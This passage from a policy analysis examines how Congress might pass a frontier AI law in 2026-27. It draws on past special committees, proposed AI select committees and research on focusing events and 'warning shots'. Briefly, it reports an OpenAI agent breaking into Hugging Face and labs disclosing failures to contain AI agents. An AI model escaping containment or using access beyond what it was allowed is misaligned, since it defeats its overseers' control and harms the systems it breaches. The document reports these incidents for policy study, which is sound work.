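Cruz had left open the possibility of a markup after the election. Faisal reported that, as of November 27, there was no consensus bill and none of the outlines had reached a floor vote. By December 4, the Associated Press was writing mainly about the next Congress (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms*, 2026). Every pending bill lapses on January 3.

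The election made a deal in 2026 harder to reach. Republicans have more reason to settle now, since a bill written under Cruz and Guthrie would probably override more state law than one written under Cantwell and Pallone. Democrats have the opposite incentive and can wait a month. Klobuchar and Trahan could argue that waiting gains little, because Trump can veto a bill in either Congress. Trahan said in June that "something needs to happen this year," according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). She would have to persuade colleagues who expect to chair the committees in four weeks.

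## Special committees: atomic energy, homeland security, climate and the proposals for AI

Several senators want the Congress that begins in January 2027 to set up a committee on artificial intelligence. Congress has done this before for subjects split among many committees. Usually one chamber creates a select committee, which handles a single subject, often for a limited time. Less often, the House and Senate create a joint committee with members from both. The most important feature of either is whether it can report bills, because a panel without that power has to persuade the standing committees to act.

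The House can create a select committee by majority vote, sometimes in the rules package it adopts on the first day of a new Congress, while a Senate resolution to create one may need 60 votes. Oleszek (2007), in *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes*, explains that House select committees usually end with the Congress that created them, though the House has renewed some several times. A joint committee needs the agreement of both chambers, and also the president's signature if Congress creates it by statute rather than by concurrent resolution.

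### Atomic energy: one committee in control

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the best example of a special committee writing a comprehensive law on a dangerous technology. In the fall of 1945 the House Military Affairs Committee approved a bill that many atomic scientists opposed because they feared it would keep atomic energy under military control. The Senate set up a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term Connecticut Democrat, who hired a physicist as scientific adviser and held months of hearings. McMahon's bill became law almost a year after Hiroshima and transferred the weapons program from the Army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission.

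The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. Neither party could hold more than five of either chamber's nine seats. Every bill primarily about atomic energy went to this committee, which could report it to both chambers. No other permanent joint committee in modern times has had that power. Because the same members wrote the text for both chambers, the House and Senate had less to negotiate. When their versions did differ, the negotiators usually came from the joint committee too.

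The committee also had unusual access to information, because the act required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed." Much of that information was secret, so other members of Congress found it hard to challenge the committee's judgment. From 1954 the commission needed the committee's authorization for new construction, and from 1963 for all its spending. In a 1963 study, Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal wrote that it was probably the most powerful congressional committee in the country's history.

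Its members often wanted to move faster than the commission did. McMahon pressed President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and later members backed nuclear submarines and civilian power plants. In 1957, when private companies would not build reactors without protection from lawsuits, the committee wrote the Price-Anderson Act, which capped damages from a nuclear accident at $560 million, with the government covering $500 million of it.

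Critics came to see the committee as the industry's promoter. Its members' influence grew with the industry, and by the late 1960s people worried about reactor safety or nuclear waste found few allies among them. But the committee did not always defer to the commission. In 1956 the commission approved a reactor near Detroit although its safety advisers had doubts. Clinton Anderson, a New Mexico Democrat who then chaired the committee, protested, and the 1957 act required the commission to publish its advisers' reports and hold a public hearing on each reactor application. The committee was more willing to attack the commission's secrecy than to question whether the country should build reactors quickly.

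Opponents of nuclear power took their case outside the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and other committees held hearings on pollution from reactors. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, into a separate regulator and a research agency. The government operations committees handled that bill. Two of the joint committee's strongest defenders, Chet Holifield of California and John Pastore of Rhode Island, had retired by the end of 1976. In January 1977 the House took away the joint committee's power over bills and divided its jurisdiction among five standing committees, and Congress abolished it later that year. Baumgartner and Jones use nuclear power as one of their main examples of a monopoly that broke up.

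The joint committee therefore solved fragmentation for about 25 years, but under conditions that do not hold for frontier AI. The government owned the bomb program and all the nuclear material, so there was no industry to resist a law in 1946. Nobody doubted that the technology was dangerous, and the main argument was over whether soldiers or civilians should control it. Congress also set up the committee and the agency together, before many committees had established claims to the subject, whereas committees in both the House and the Senate already have established claims to AI.

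### Homeland security: one bill, many overseers

In June 2002, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush proposed a Department of Homeland Security made up of 22 existing agencies. Nearly every agency was overseen by a committee that did not want to lose it. On June 19 the House created a Select Committee on Homeland Security with nine members, most of them party leaders. Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader, chaired it, and Nancy Pelosi was the senior Democrat.

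The bill also went to twelve other committees, which had until July 12 to recommend changes. Some voted to keep their agencies out of the department, as the Transportation Committee did with the Coast Guard. Armey's committee combined the recommendations it accepted and overruled most attempts to keep agencies out. The House passed the resulting bill on July 26 by 295 to 132, five weeks after creating Armey's committee.

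The Senate took until November to pass the bill, mainly because Democrats and President Bush disagreed over the union rights of the department's employees. Bush signed the act on November 25. The select committee had settled the rivalry over agencies in the House, where majority party leaders already wanted a bill and could set deadlines, but it could not resolve a dispute between the parties in the Senate.

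Nobody in Congress had clear responsibility for overseeing the new Department of Homeland Security. In January 2003 the House set up a second select committee, which could handle legislation and conduct oversight. Its 50 members included chairs of standing committees that stood to lose jurisdiction. House leaders wanted a single point of oversight for the department, which had about 180,000 people, and asked the panel to recommend permanent changes by September 2004.

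In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees of Congress. One expert told the commission that this was perhaps the largest obstacle to the department's development. The commission urged Congress to choose one permanent committee in each chamber, with nonpartisan staff, as the "single, principal point of oversight and review."

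Congress only partly followed the advice. The House created a standing Committee on Homeland Security on January 4, 2005. But according to Oleszek, the Rules Committee's chair put a statement in the official record confirming that ten other committees would keep jurisdiction over parts of homeland security, including Financial Services, which kept terrorist financing. In October 2004 the Senate had added homeland security to the name of its Governmental Affairs Committee, but left the Coast Guard and airport security with Commerce and the Secret Service with Judiciary. Later counts of the committees and subcommittees that oversee the department exceeded 90.

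After further negotiation over the new boundaries, the chairs of the House Homeland Security and Transportation committees agreed in 2007 that Homeland Security would have jurisdiction over the government's emergency preparedness work only where it related to terrorism. Bills on general disaster preparedness would go to Transportation, although Homeland Security would keep a jurisdictional interest in them. The House did not pass a full reauthorization of the Department of Homeland Security until 2017, and that bill died in the Senate.

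An AI committee could have the same result. Leaders can make chairs give up part of a bill for a few weeks under a deadline, but taking jurisdiction away permanently is much harder. If the new panel takes some of the subject and the existing committees each keep a share, the department or company it oversees has one more committee to answer to.

### Climate: attention without the power to report bills

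After Democrats won the House in 2006, Speaker Pelosi wanted a committee on climate change. John Dingell, who again chaired Energy and Commerce and had defended it against a rival energy committee in 1980, said such panels were about as useful as "feathers on a fish." Pelosi and Dingell compromised in early 2007 on a Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, which could investigate but could not report bills. Edward Markey of Massachusetts chaired the committee, which had nine Democrats and six Republicans.

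Lewallen compared the climate select committee with other committees from 2007 to 2010 and found that it held the most hearings on climate change and alternative energy, and on environmental and energy policy in general. It also called different witnesses, so Congress heard from a wider range of sources. The committee had subpoena power, and in 2008 it voted to subpoena documents about greenhouse gases that the EPA had refused to hand over.

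It is much harder to tell whether the hearings produced legislation. In November 2008 House Democrats replaced Dingell as chair of Energy and Commerce with Henry Waxman of California, who wanted stronger climate rules. In 2009 Waxman and Markey, who by then also chaired the Energy and Commerce subcommittee with jurisdiction over the subject, introduced a bill to limit emissions and let companies trade permits. Markey's two years of hearings may have helped prepare the bill, but it came out of Energy and Commerce, and the change of chair probably mattered more than the select committee did.

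The House referred the climate bill to nine committees. Pelosi gave the eight committees other than Waxman's a June deadline, and Waxman won over the Agriculture Committee's chair, Collin Peterson of Minnesota, by letting the Agriculture Department oversee farmers' part in the scheme. The House passed the bill by 219 to 212 on June 26, 2009, six weeks after it was introduced. In the Senate, the Environment Committee approved a similar bill that November while its Republicans boycotted the meeting. Harry Reid gave up on a floor vote in July 2010 because the sponsors could not find 60 votes.

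Republicans took the House in 2011 and did not renew the committee. Democrats created another climate committee in 2019, which could not report bills or issue subpoenas, and Republicans ended it in 2023. A committee that one party creates against the other's wishes is likely to last only as long as that party's majority.

The House select committee on China, which began in January 2023 with broad support from both parties, did better. It cannot report bills either, but in March 2024 its chair, Mike Gallagher, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced a bill to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Energy and Commerce approved the bill two days later by 50 to 0, and it became law in April as part of a foreign aid package. The select committee had supplied a finished text that the standing committee's leaders wanted to pass. The law put a severe duty on one foreign-owned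 company, so members could vote for it without regulating any American one.

### What the 2026 proposals would create

Calls for an AI committee grew after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Senate leaders of both parties to ask for a select committee from the start of the next Congress. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, published by his office, describes a panel with bipartisan leadership and subpoena power that would produce "actionable legislative recommendations." Its subjects would include national security, jobs, children, privacy, elections and energy. Gallego argued that Congress could act without first settling experts' disagreements about the odds of disaster.

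Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, made a similar request on September 29, the day the Senate's bipartisan talks publicly stalled. Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Luján wanted a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy.

John Hickenlooper took up the idea during the race for Senate majority leader. In a November 19 letter, he suggested a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with AI, which would complement the existing committees (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). In the letter, he did not specify the committee's powers, membership or end date, but he did mention the political advantage of making Democrats the party that Americans trust on AI. That might appeal to a caucus choosing its leader, but Republicans would have less reason to join a panel whose sponsors expect it to help Democrats.

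Chris Van Hollen went further in his reply to Hickenlooper. Giella reports that he wants a bipartisan joint committee because AI touches every standing committee in the Senate. The joint committee would hear from a range of experts and develop legislation, while existing committees would get more support for their own oversight. Van Hollen also wants to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, an expert body that advised Congress from the 1970s until lawmakers defunded it in 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so reviving it would mainly take an appropriation.

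The narrowest proposal comes from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Its article *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a joint panel on automated AI research and development, a threat the think tank considers urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. A narrow subject would threaten fewer committee chairs than Gallego's long list, and it fits the concern about self-improving AI shared by Hickenlooper, Van Hollen and Greg Casar.

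In the House, the idea began with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, who suggested in December 2024 that a special committee could guide bills through the standing committees, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The following February he told Axios (2025) that the House should set one up. An item on the *Artificial Intelligence* page of Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes the request to Republican leaders as one for a committee that would draft legislation, but the leaders did not create it. Obernolte will be in the minority in January, but Lieu, who led the House AI task force with him, is the presumptive chair of the House Democratic Caucus and would be well placed to press for one.

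| Committee | Members | Role in legislation | Subpoenas | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | 9 senators, 9 representatives | Reported bills to both chambers | Yes | 1946–77 |
| House homeland security panel of 2002 | 9 representatives, mostly leaders | Reported one bill | Played no part | A few months |
| House climate committee | 15 representatives | None | Yes | 2007–11 |
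| Gallego's proposal | Senators, with bipartisan leadership | Would recommend legislation | Yes | From January 2027, end date unclear |
| Van Hollen's proposal | Members of both chambers | Would develop legislation | Unclear | Unclear |

Gallego's panel would resemble the climate committee more than the other two, with a stronger guarantee of cooperation between the parties. Van Hollen's would have a membership like the atomic energy committee's, but it is unclear whether it would have that committee's power over bills. An AI committee would also gain less from hearings than the climate committee did, because AI already has lawmakers' attention in 2026, with more bills and hearings than members can follow.

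Subpoenas could be more useful. A few companies hold the most important evidence about frontier models, and lawmakers without formal powers can only ask for it. In late September, according to Rep. Lieu's office, three House Democrats who lead their party's AI work demanded that five technology executives hand over information about cyberattacks by rogue agents. As members of the minority, they could not compel an answer. But standing committees can already issue subpoenas, and Hendrix and Jackson note that Democrats will gain that power in both chambers on January 3. The new panel would add staff who work only on AI, which would help when a company's answers are technical. Congress might also adopt a version of the 1946 rule and order CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, to keep the committee fully informed.

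Congress can also guarantee a vote on a joint select committee's bill. In 2011 it created a joint select committee on deficit reduction, with six members from each chamber and equal numbers from each party. If a majority of the committee agreed on a bill, both chambers had to vote on it by late December, without amendments and without needing 60 votes in the Senate. These rules removed nearly every veto point after the committee stage, but the members never agreed on a bill. Two joint select committees that Congress set up in 2018, on pensions and on the budget process, also ended without agreeing on a bill. Congress created all three by statute, and doing the same for AI would require President Trump's signature.

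Senators who want a panel that can write legislation have a better model in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. The Senate created it in 1976, after investigations into abuses by the intelligence agencies, and gave it the power to report bills. Four committees already handled intelligence matters, and the Senate reserved eight of the 15 seats for their members in exchange for jurisdiction. The majority party has only one more seat than the minority, and the vice chair comes from the minority. The committee wrote the Senate's cybersecurity bill of 2015. No senator calling for an AI committee has publicly proposed a bargain this detailed.

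### Objections from current and future chairs

Ted Cruz, who chairs Senate Commerce until January, said that taking AI away from the standing committees "makes no sense" (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). Cruz has an obvious interest in protecting a committee where he will remain the senior Republican, but his objection deserves an answer. Commerce has staff who know the subject, an AI accountability bill it approved in 2024, and a draft its members negotiated for months. It also oversees the department that most frontier bills would put in charge. A new committee would have to build that knowledge while the standing committee continued to oversee the department.

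Most of the proposals would not take AI away from any existing committee, though. Hickenlooper and Van Hollen both want a panel that works alongside the standing committees. This meets Cruz's objection, but if the panel can't report bills, its text still has to go through Commerce, where Cruz and his Democratic successor would keep every power they have now to change or delay it. That makes it hard for a sponsor to remove the chairs' veto while protecting their jurisdiction.

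Incoming Democratic chairs have worried about delay. They plan to start work in January, and a new committee would need a resolution, members, staff and rules before it could hold a hearing. Pelosi announced the climate committee in January 2007, but the House did not approve it until March. A Senate resolution could take longer if Republicans objected, since Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats. The standing committees might also wait for the new panel's recommendations, or use the panel as an excuse not to act.

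The homeland security panel of 2002 finished its work in five weeks, which shows that delay is avoidable. But it started with a bill from the president, standing committees did the detailed work, and its chair ran the House floor. An AI panel that had to study the subject first would look more like the 2024 task force, whose 24 members came from 20 committees. The task force's December report endorsed no particular bill, and the next Congress began without legislative text to pass.

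The history of nuclear power suggests a further, substantive objection to a single AI committee. An industry can befriend the members of one committee more easily than those of many, especially if the members come to see their job as helping the United States win a race with China, as many lawmakers already describe AI. Fragmentation gave critics of reactors other committees to turn to, and critics of AI companies might lose that option if one panel controlled the subject. Reserving seats for members of other committees, as the intelligence committee does, could reduce this risk, as could an end date that forced the Senate to reconsider the panel after a few years.

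### Cheaper ways to coordinate committees

House and Senate leaders can do much of a special committee's work with tools they already have. The simplest is to name one lead committee and support it. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise did this in June 2026, when he said, according to Roll Call, that he would look to Brett Guthrie's Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation instead of to Obernolte. Naming a lead avoids confusion, but it gives that committee's chair a veto. Guthrie used his in September, when he decided not to advance the FRONTIER Act. With Frank Pallone as chair, choosing the same committee could speed up a bill.

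Chairs can also divide the subject by written agreement. Oleszek describes how they negotiate memoranda of understanding, publish them and file them with the parliamentarian, who follows them when referring bills. Pallone and the incoming Judiciary chair could agree, for example, that liability goes to Judiciary and testing to Energy and Commerce. Such a deal would need no funding and would take effect at once. It would be hard to reach if both chairs thought that whoever handled the first frontier AI law would control the subject for decades.

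A task force can draft a bill without any change to committee jurisdictions. Speaker Newt Gingrich set up many of them in 1995 and chose the members, task and deadline for each, which annoyed some committee chairs. House Democrats already have a similar body, an AI commission. Zoe Lofgren's office announced that Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee would lead it, with Lofgren and Pallone, the senior Democrats on Science and on Energy and Commerce, as ex officio co-chairs. Lieu said in June that it would give Hakeem Jeffries a framework by the end of the year. If Democrats won the House and Lofgren and Pallone became chairs, the two chairs with the strongest claims to a House bill would already have helped write the framework. But the commission has no Republicans, so its framework will need changes before it can get 60 votes in the Senate.

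House rules let the Speaker, with the House's approval, send a bill to a temporary ad hoc committee whose members come from the committees of jurisdiction. Speaker Tip O'Neill did this in 1977 for President Carter's energy plan. Five standing committees worked on their parts under a deadline, and an ad hoc committee of about 40 members combined them into one package. The Rules Committee then limited amendments to keep the package intact on the floor. The House passed it in August 1977, less than four months after Carter proposed it. The Senate broke the plan into separate bills, and Congress did not finish them until October 1978.

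An ad hoc committee is probably the best of these options for a broad frontier AI bill. It would dissolve when its work ended, so the standing chairs would not permanently lose jurisdiction. Democrats could create it in January by majority vote. Alternatively, the Rules Committee could bring two committees' bills to the floor one after the other, under an order combining them if both pass.

None of these devices works in the Senate, where the majority leader has no Rules Committee to control amendments. The nearest equivalent is a package the leader assembles from several committees. Chuck Schumer did this in 2021, when he asked committee chairs to write a bill on competition with China. The Senate passed the combined text 68 to 32 that June, and part of it became the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. A spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with incoming chairs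 on an AI agenda, so that Democrats could "hit the ground running" in January.

The 2021 package offered billions of dollars to chipmakers and research universities, which made it easier to find Republican votes. A frontier AI package would mostly impose duties. It would also have to pass a Senate where Democrats lack 60 votes and then go to a president who called the danger a hoax. Still, a package could begin from the chairs' existing drafts, and Schumer would not need anyone's permission to start. Van Hollen's joint committee would need a vote in both chambers before it could start drafting.

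## Which events could bring a law on catastrophic AI risk

A better committee arrangement would make a frontier AI bill easier to pass but would not give leaders a reason to want one. In the earlier cases, that reason usually came from something outside the committees, such as a poisonous medicine or Vermont's labeling law. Researchers have studied disasters more closely than other triggers, and they find that a disaster seldom changes the law by itself.

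### Birkland's research on focusing events

John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" and applied it broadly, even to powerful symbols and lawmakers' personal experiences. The political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed the term in *After Disaster* (1997) so that researchers could measure it. His definition covers only events that are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or suggest future harm, affect a definable place or community, and become known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will get.

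Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland recorded each event's deaths, property damage and reach, then measured how attention to the subject changed afterwards. Congress's response depended heavily on which groups were organized. Earthquake scientists and engineers asked for research and stronger buildings after each major quake. No comparable group lobbied on hurricanes, so hearings after them dealt mostly with relief.

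A disaster can help pass a bill that Congress has already been debating, as happened with oil spills. Congress had argued for about 15 years over a general oil spill law, largely because the House wanted to override stricter state liability rules and the Senate did not. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. The House gave way, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 let states keep their own rules. The current dispute over preempting state AI laws is similar, which suggests that companies seeking preemption have reason to seek a deal before a disaster.

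Birkland originally thought disasters made the causes of a problem clearer, but in a later conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he calls that view incomplete at best. The September 11 hijackers got past weak airport screening and through unlocked cockpit doors, yet the attacks revived almost every existing idea about aviation security. Six weeks later, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which mostly granted powers conservatives had wanted for years. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, parents, video games and a lack of school funding. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, which were among the few responses available to it.

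Birkland concludes that a focusing event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but only if a proposal is ready. Advocates have to link their ideas to the event while people are alarmed, whereas defenders of current policy can wait until attention fades and the drawbacks of acting become clearer.

### COVID-19 and laboratory safety

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, but Congress passed little legislation on laboratory safety in response. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) tested whether the pandemic met Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it built up over weeks and spread across the world, and health officials knew about it before most of the public did.

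COVID-19 got Congress's attention. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new diseases in the *Congressional Record* from 1995 to 2020 and found that COVID-19 increased them far more than earlier outbreaks had. Congress enacted eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020, but none was meant to prevent another pandemic. They funded testing and treatment, supported businesses and workers, or loosened the rules of existing programs.

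Later Congresses did slightly more. Lawmakers dropped about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's main spending package, but in December 2022 they passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act as part of a government funding bill. One section of the act, now *42 U.S.C. § 6627* (2022), deals with federally funded research on enhanced pathogens. But the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that no overarching federal law on laboratory safety has enforceable penalties. The partial exception is the program for dangerous pathogens that Congress strengthened after the anthrax letters killed five people.

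Senator Rand Paul has tried to go further with the Risky Research Review Act, which would create a board to review federal funding for high-risk research. His committee, Senate Homeland Security, approved the bill 8 to 1 in the last Congress, but it never reached the floor. The committee approved it again, 11 to 2, in July 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025).

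In July 2026 the executive branch instead announced an end to federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen in ways that could make it more harmful or contagious. The policy does not cover privately funded work for now, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. A microbiology society objected that the policy would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks.

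The anthrax letters killed five people and COVID-19 killed a million Americans, but the letters led to a stricter law on laboratories. A likely reason is that nobody doubted where the letters came from. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or an animal, and the question became partisan. If the virus came from an animal, the pandemic provides little evidence about laboratory safety.

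### Seven kinds of trigger and their AI counterparts

| Trigger | Earlier example | AI counterpart by early December 2026 | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly disaster | Poisonous elixir, 1937 | No mass-casualty event; suicides that families and states link to chatbots | Lawsuits |
| Scandal | Robert Bork's video rentals, 1987 | Fake nude images of teenagers | Take It Down Act, 2025 |
| Insiders' warnings | Biologists' moratorium, 1974 | Mythos Preview; the September resignations | Executive order, voluntary accord, new bills |
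| State law | Vermont's food labels, 2016 | Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Preemption proposals, none passed |
| Industry demand | Stablecoin issuers, 2025 | AI companies' request for one national rule | Failed moratorium, executive order against state laws |
| Must-pass bill | Cyber incident reporting, 2022 | Annual defense authorizations | Rules for the Pentagon |
| Change of party control | New Senate majority before the GENIUS Act, 2025 | Democratic victory in November 2026 | Planned bills and investigations |

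The suicides linked to chatbots come closest to a deadly disaster. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, among other harms, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. If these cases lead to a federal law, it will probably cover chatbots and children, just as the scandal over fake nude images led to a law on images. Congress can legislate on either subject without deciding whether a model could cause mass death.

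Insiders' warnings have a poor record of producing laws. Neither the biologists' alarm of the 1970s nor the officials' cybersecurity warnings of 2012 led to one, and the warnings about AI have so far led only to executive action.

Of the events that could lead Congress to act, supporters of frontier AI rules could do the most to bring about a strict state law. The law would have to be as hard to confine to one state as Vermont's GMO labeling law, such as one that required approval before release or made developers pay for any disaster their models caused. The risk is that Congress might preempt the state law and replace it with a weak federal one, as it did in 2016.

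The last two triggers, a must-pass bill and a new majority, would matter more after some other event had given Republicans a reason to compromise. A must-pass bill helps with timing more than with agreement, and a new majority would still have to get past the Senate's 60-vote rule and the president.

### The cyber incidents of 2026

Several AI-related cyber incidents in 2026 tested how Congress responds to near misses and to harm short of catastrophe. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks (LawAI 2026). Members of Congress introduced bills, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam gave the keynote at an August event that the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) cohosted on the failures.

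The next emergency reached far more people. On October 21, PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released urgent fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days later, SC Media UK reported confirmed attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

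The PHP emergency was sudden, and the public learned of it almost as soon as officials did. But it did little visible harm, and people could reasonably draw opposite lessons from it. AI had made dangerous flaws easier to find, which supports controls on advanced models, but it had also helped defenders fix them before most attackers could use them, which supports wider access. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, which did no visible damage, could also be interpreted in different ways. The nuclear industry told Congress that its backup systems had worked.

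In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, partly by hijacking one of its AI tools. The loss was large and easy to measure, but the FBI blamed North Korea, and the security executive Ori Segal told *The Jerusalem Post* that the other steps in the attack needed no AI. Lawmakers could just as well respond with sanctions or rules for crypto exchanges as with an AI law.

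Neither October incident had led to a federal statute by early December. The House was in recess when both happened, and a few weeks is too short to judge the response. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that single events rarely open a policy window and that repeated experience more often does. A series of similar incidents could therefore lead to a statute, especially if investigators published a clear account of what the AI system did each time.

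The incidents also show that AI may not fit the pattern of earlier disasters well. Inspectors could trace every death from the 1937 elixir to one solvent, but an AI-related death may involve a developer, a company that modified the model, a criminal who used it and a victim with weak security. Harm could also build slowly, through many thefts or a gradual loss of human control, without any single event that alarms lawmakers. An extreme event could leave no Congress able to respond, whereas the disasters that preceded the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 were limited enough that survivors could legislate.

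### What voters support and what they vote on

Public concern about AI is widespread. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slow. Our World in Data (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

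These polls measure opinion, not salience, which is how much an issue affects a person's vote. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list, and through 2025 hardly anyone named AI. The September warnings have probably raised that number. But *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, from the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates campaigning on job losses, utility bills blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. Voters have encountered these issues in their own lives, and none of them is about catastrophic risk.

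Gun policy shows that broad public support does little to pass a law when supporters don't treat the issue as a priority. In April 2013, four months after the Sandy Hook school shooting, about nine in ten Americans favored background checks for more gun buyers. A Senate amendment to require them failed with 54 votes, short of the 60 it needed. Americans who opposed the checks were fewer but more likely to base their vote on the issue. The 91% support for AI guardrails in the Quinnipiac poll could prove just as weak, since respondents could say yes without giving anything up.

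Opponents of AI rules may have less of an advantage than opponents of gun control. Gun owners are a large and organized group of voters, while AI companies' influence comes mostly from money, and their campaign groups did poorly in November. If no large bloc of voters opposes frontier rules, a moderate rise in public attention might be enough to pass them. A sponsor could also attach frontier duties to a bill on a subject voters already care about, such as children's safety, though the duties would then face that bill's opponents too.

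### The debate over warning shots

In AI governance, a "warning shot" is a limited incident that reveals a larger danger. Many writers have hoped that one would lead governments to act. Others doubt that governments would recognize a warning shot, or respond well if they did.

In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues against relying on such incidents. A reader's comment there quotes the writer Gwern, who said in response to the threatening behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation." An event that alarms one person can look to another like a bug that engineers can fix, as the PHP emergency showed.

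Even a clear disaster might lead lawmakers to address the wrong danger. *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy mistake that humans could survive and learn from. Any survivable disaster would therefore come from a much weaker system, and lawmakers might respond only to that system's misuse. This argument assumes that dangerous ability arrives suddenly. If AI systems become harder to control gradually, lawmakers could learn something about later models from failures such as July's.

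Skeptics may also change their minds very little. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study that asked people who doubted the danger to imagine a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. Their estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.25%. So small an increase seems stubborn after 100,000 deaths, but reasonable after $10 billion in damage, which is less than twice the Binance theft. Lawmakers could still regulate a technology that has killed many people without believing it could cause extinction.

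*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) makes the best-known argument from COVID-19 about whether a disaster would lead to AI regulation. Soares argued that if governments could not restrict gain-of-function research after a pandemic, they were unlikely to restrict AI after a smaller shock. Few commercial interests depend on gain-of-function research, whereas enormous ones depend on AI. He had previously urged people in the effective altruism movement to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI.

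Some replies objected that COVID-19 was only one case. Governments reacted strongly to the September 11 attacks, and they prepared for the Y2K bug and for asteroid strikes before either did harm. The July 2026 policy on gain-of-function research also weakens Soares's example, although it took six years, came from the executive branch and covers only federally supported work. The policy is not evidence that Congress can act on a disputed warning.

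The quality of a law passed in alarm depends on what advocates have prepared. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the response to such an event could be good or bad, so earlier work may have a large effect. The Patriot Act shows how quickly Congress can adopt old proposals after an attack, including some only loosely related to it. After an AI-assisted attack, the most readily available bills might expand surveillance or restrict foreign companies without changing developers' duties.

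A warning could even make competition between developers worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and everyone suffers if an unsafe system causes a disaster. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 0. A company thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%. If a disaster costs everyone *D*, then:

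- going first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × *D*
- letting the rival go first is worth −0.3 × *D*

The advantage of going first is 8 + 0.1 × *D*. If a warning shot raises the company's estimate of *D* from 10 to 100, that advantage doubles from 9 to 18, because the company has more reason to keep the less careful rival from winning. If it thought both systems equally safe, *D* would cancel out, so the warning would not change the advantage. A law could change the result by making developers pay for harm their own systems cause. With *D* at 100, the company would have to expect a bill of 90 before going first stopped being worthwhile. It might be impossible to collect the money after a real catastrophe, so the law would need to require insurance or payment in advance. The model leaves out other motives for restraint, such as employees' objections, but it explains why developers who fear a catastrophe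 might still need a law to slow them down.

Writers disagree about how governments would react to a warning shot, but many of them agree that waiting for one is a mistake. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers an AI-caused pandemic, several military uses and attacks on critical infrastructure, and finds it plausible that no warning shot will produce an adequate response. *Warning shots* (2026) is more hopeful about small incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, which draw attention from people who have not been following the subject. But it adds that an AI incident could kill everyone without any earlier warning.

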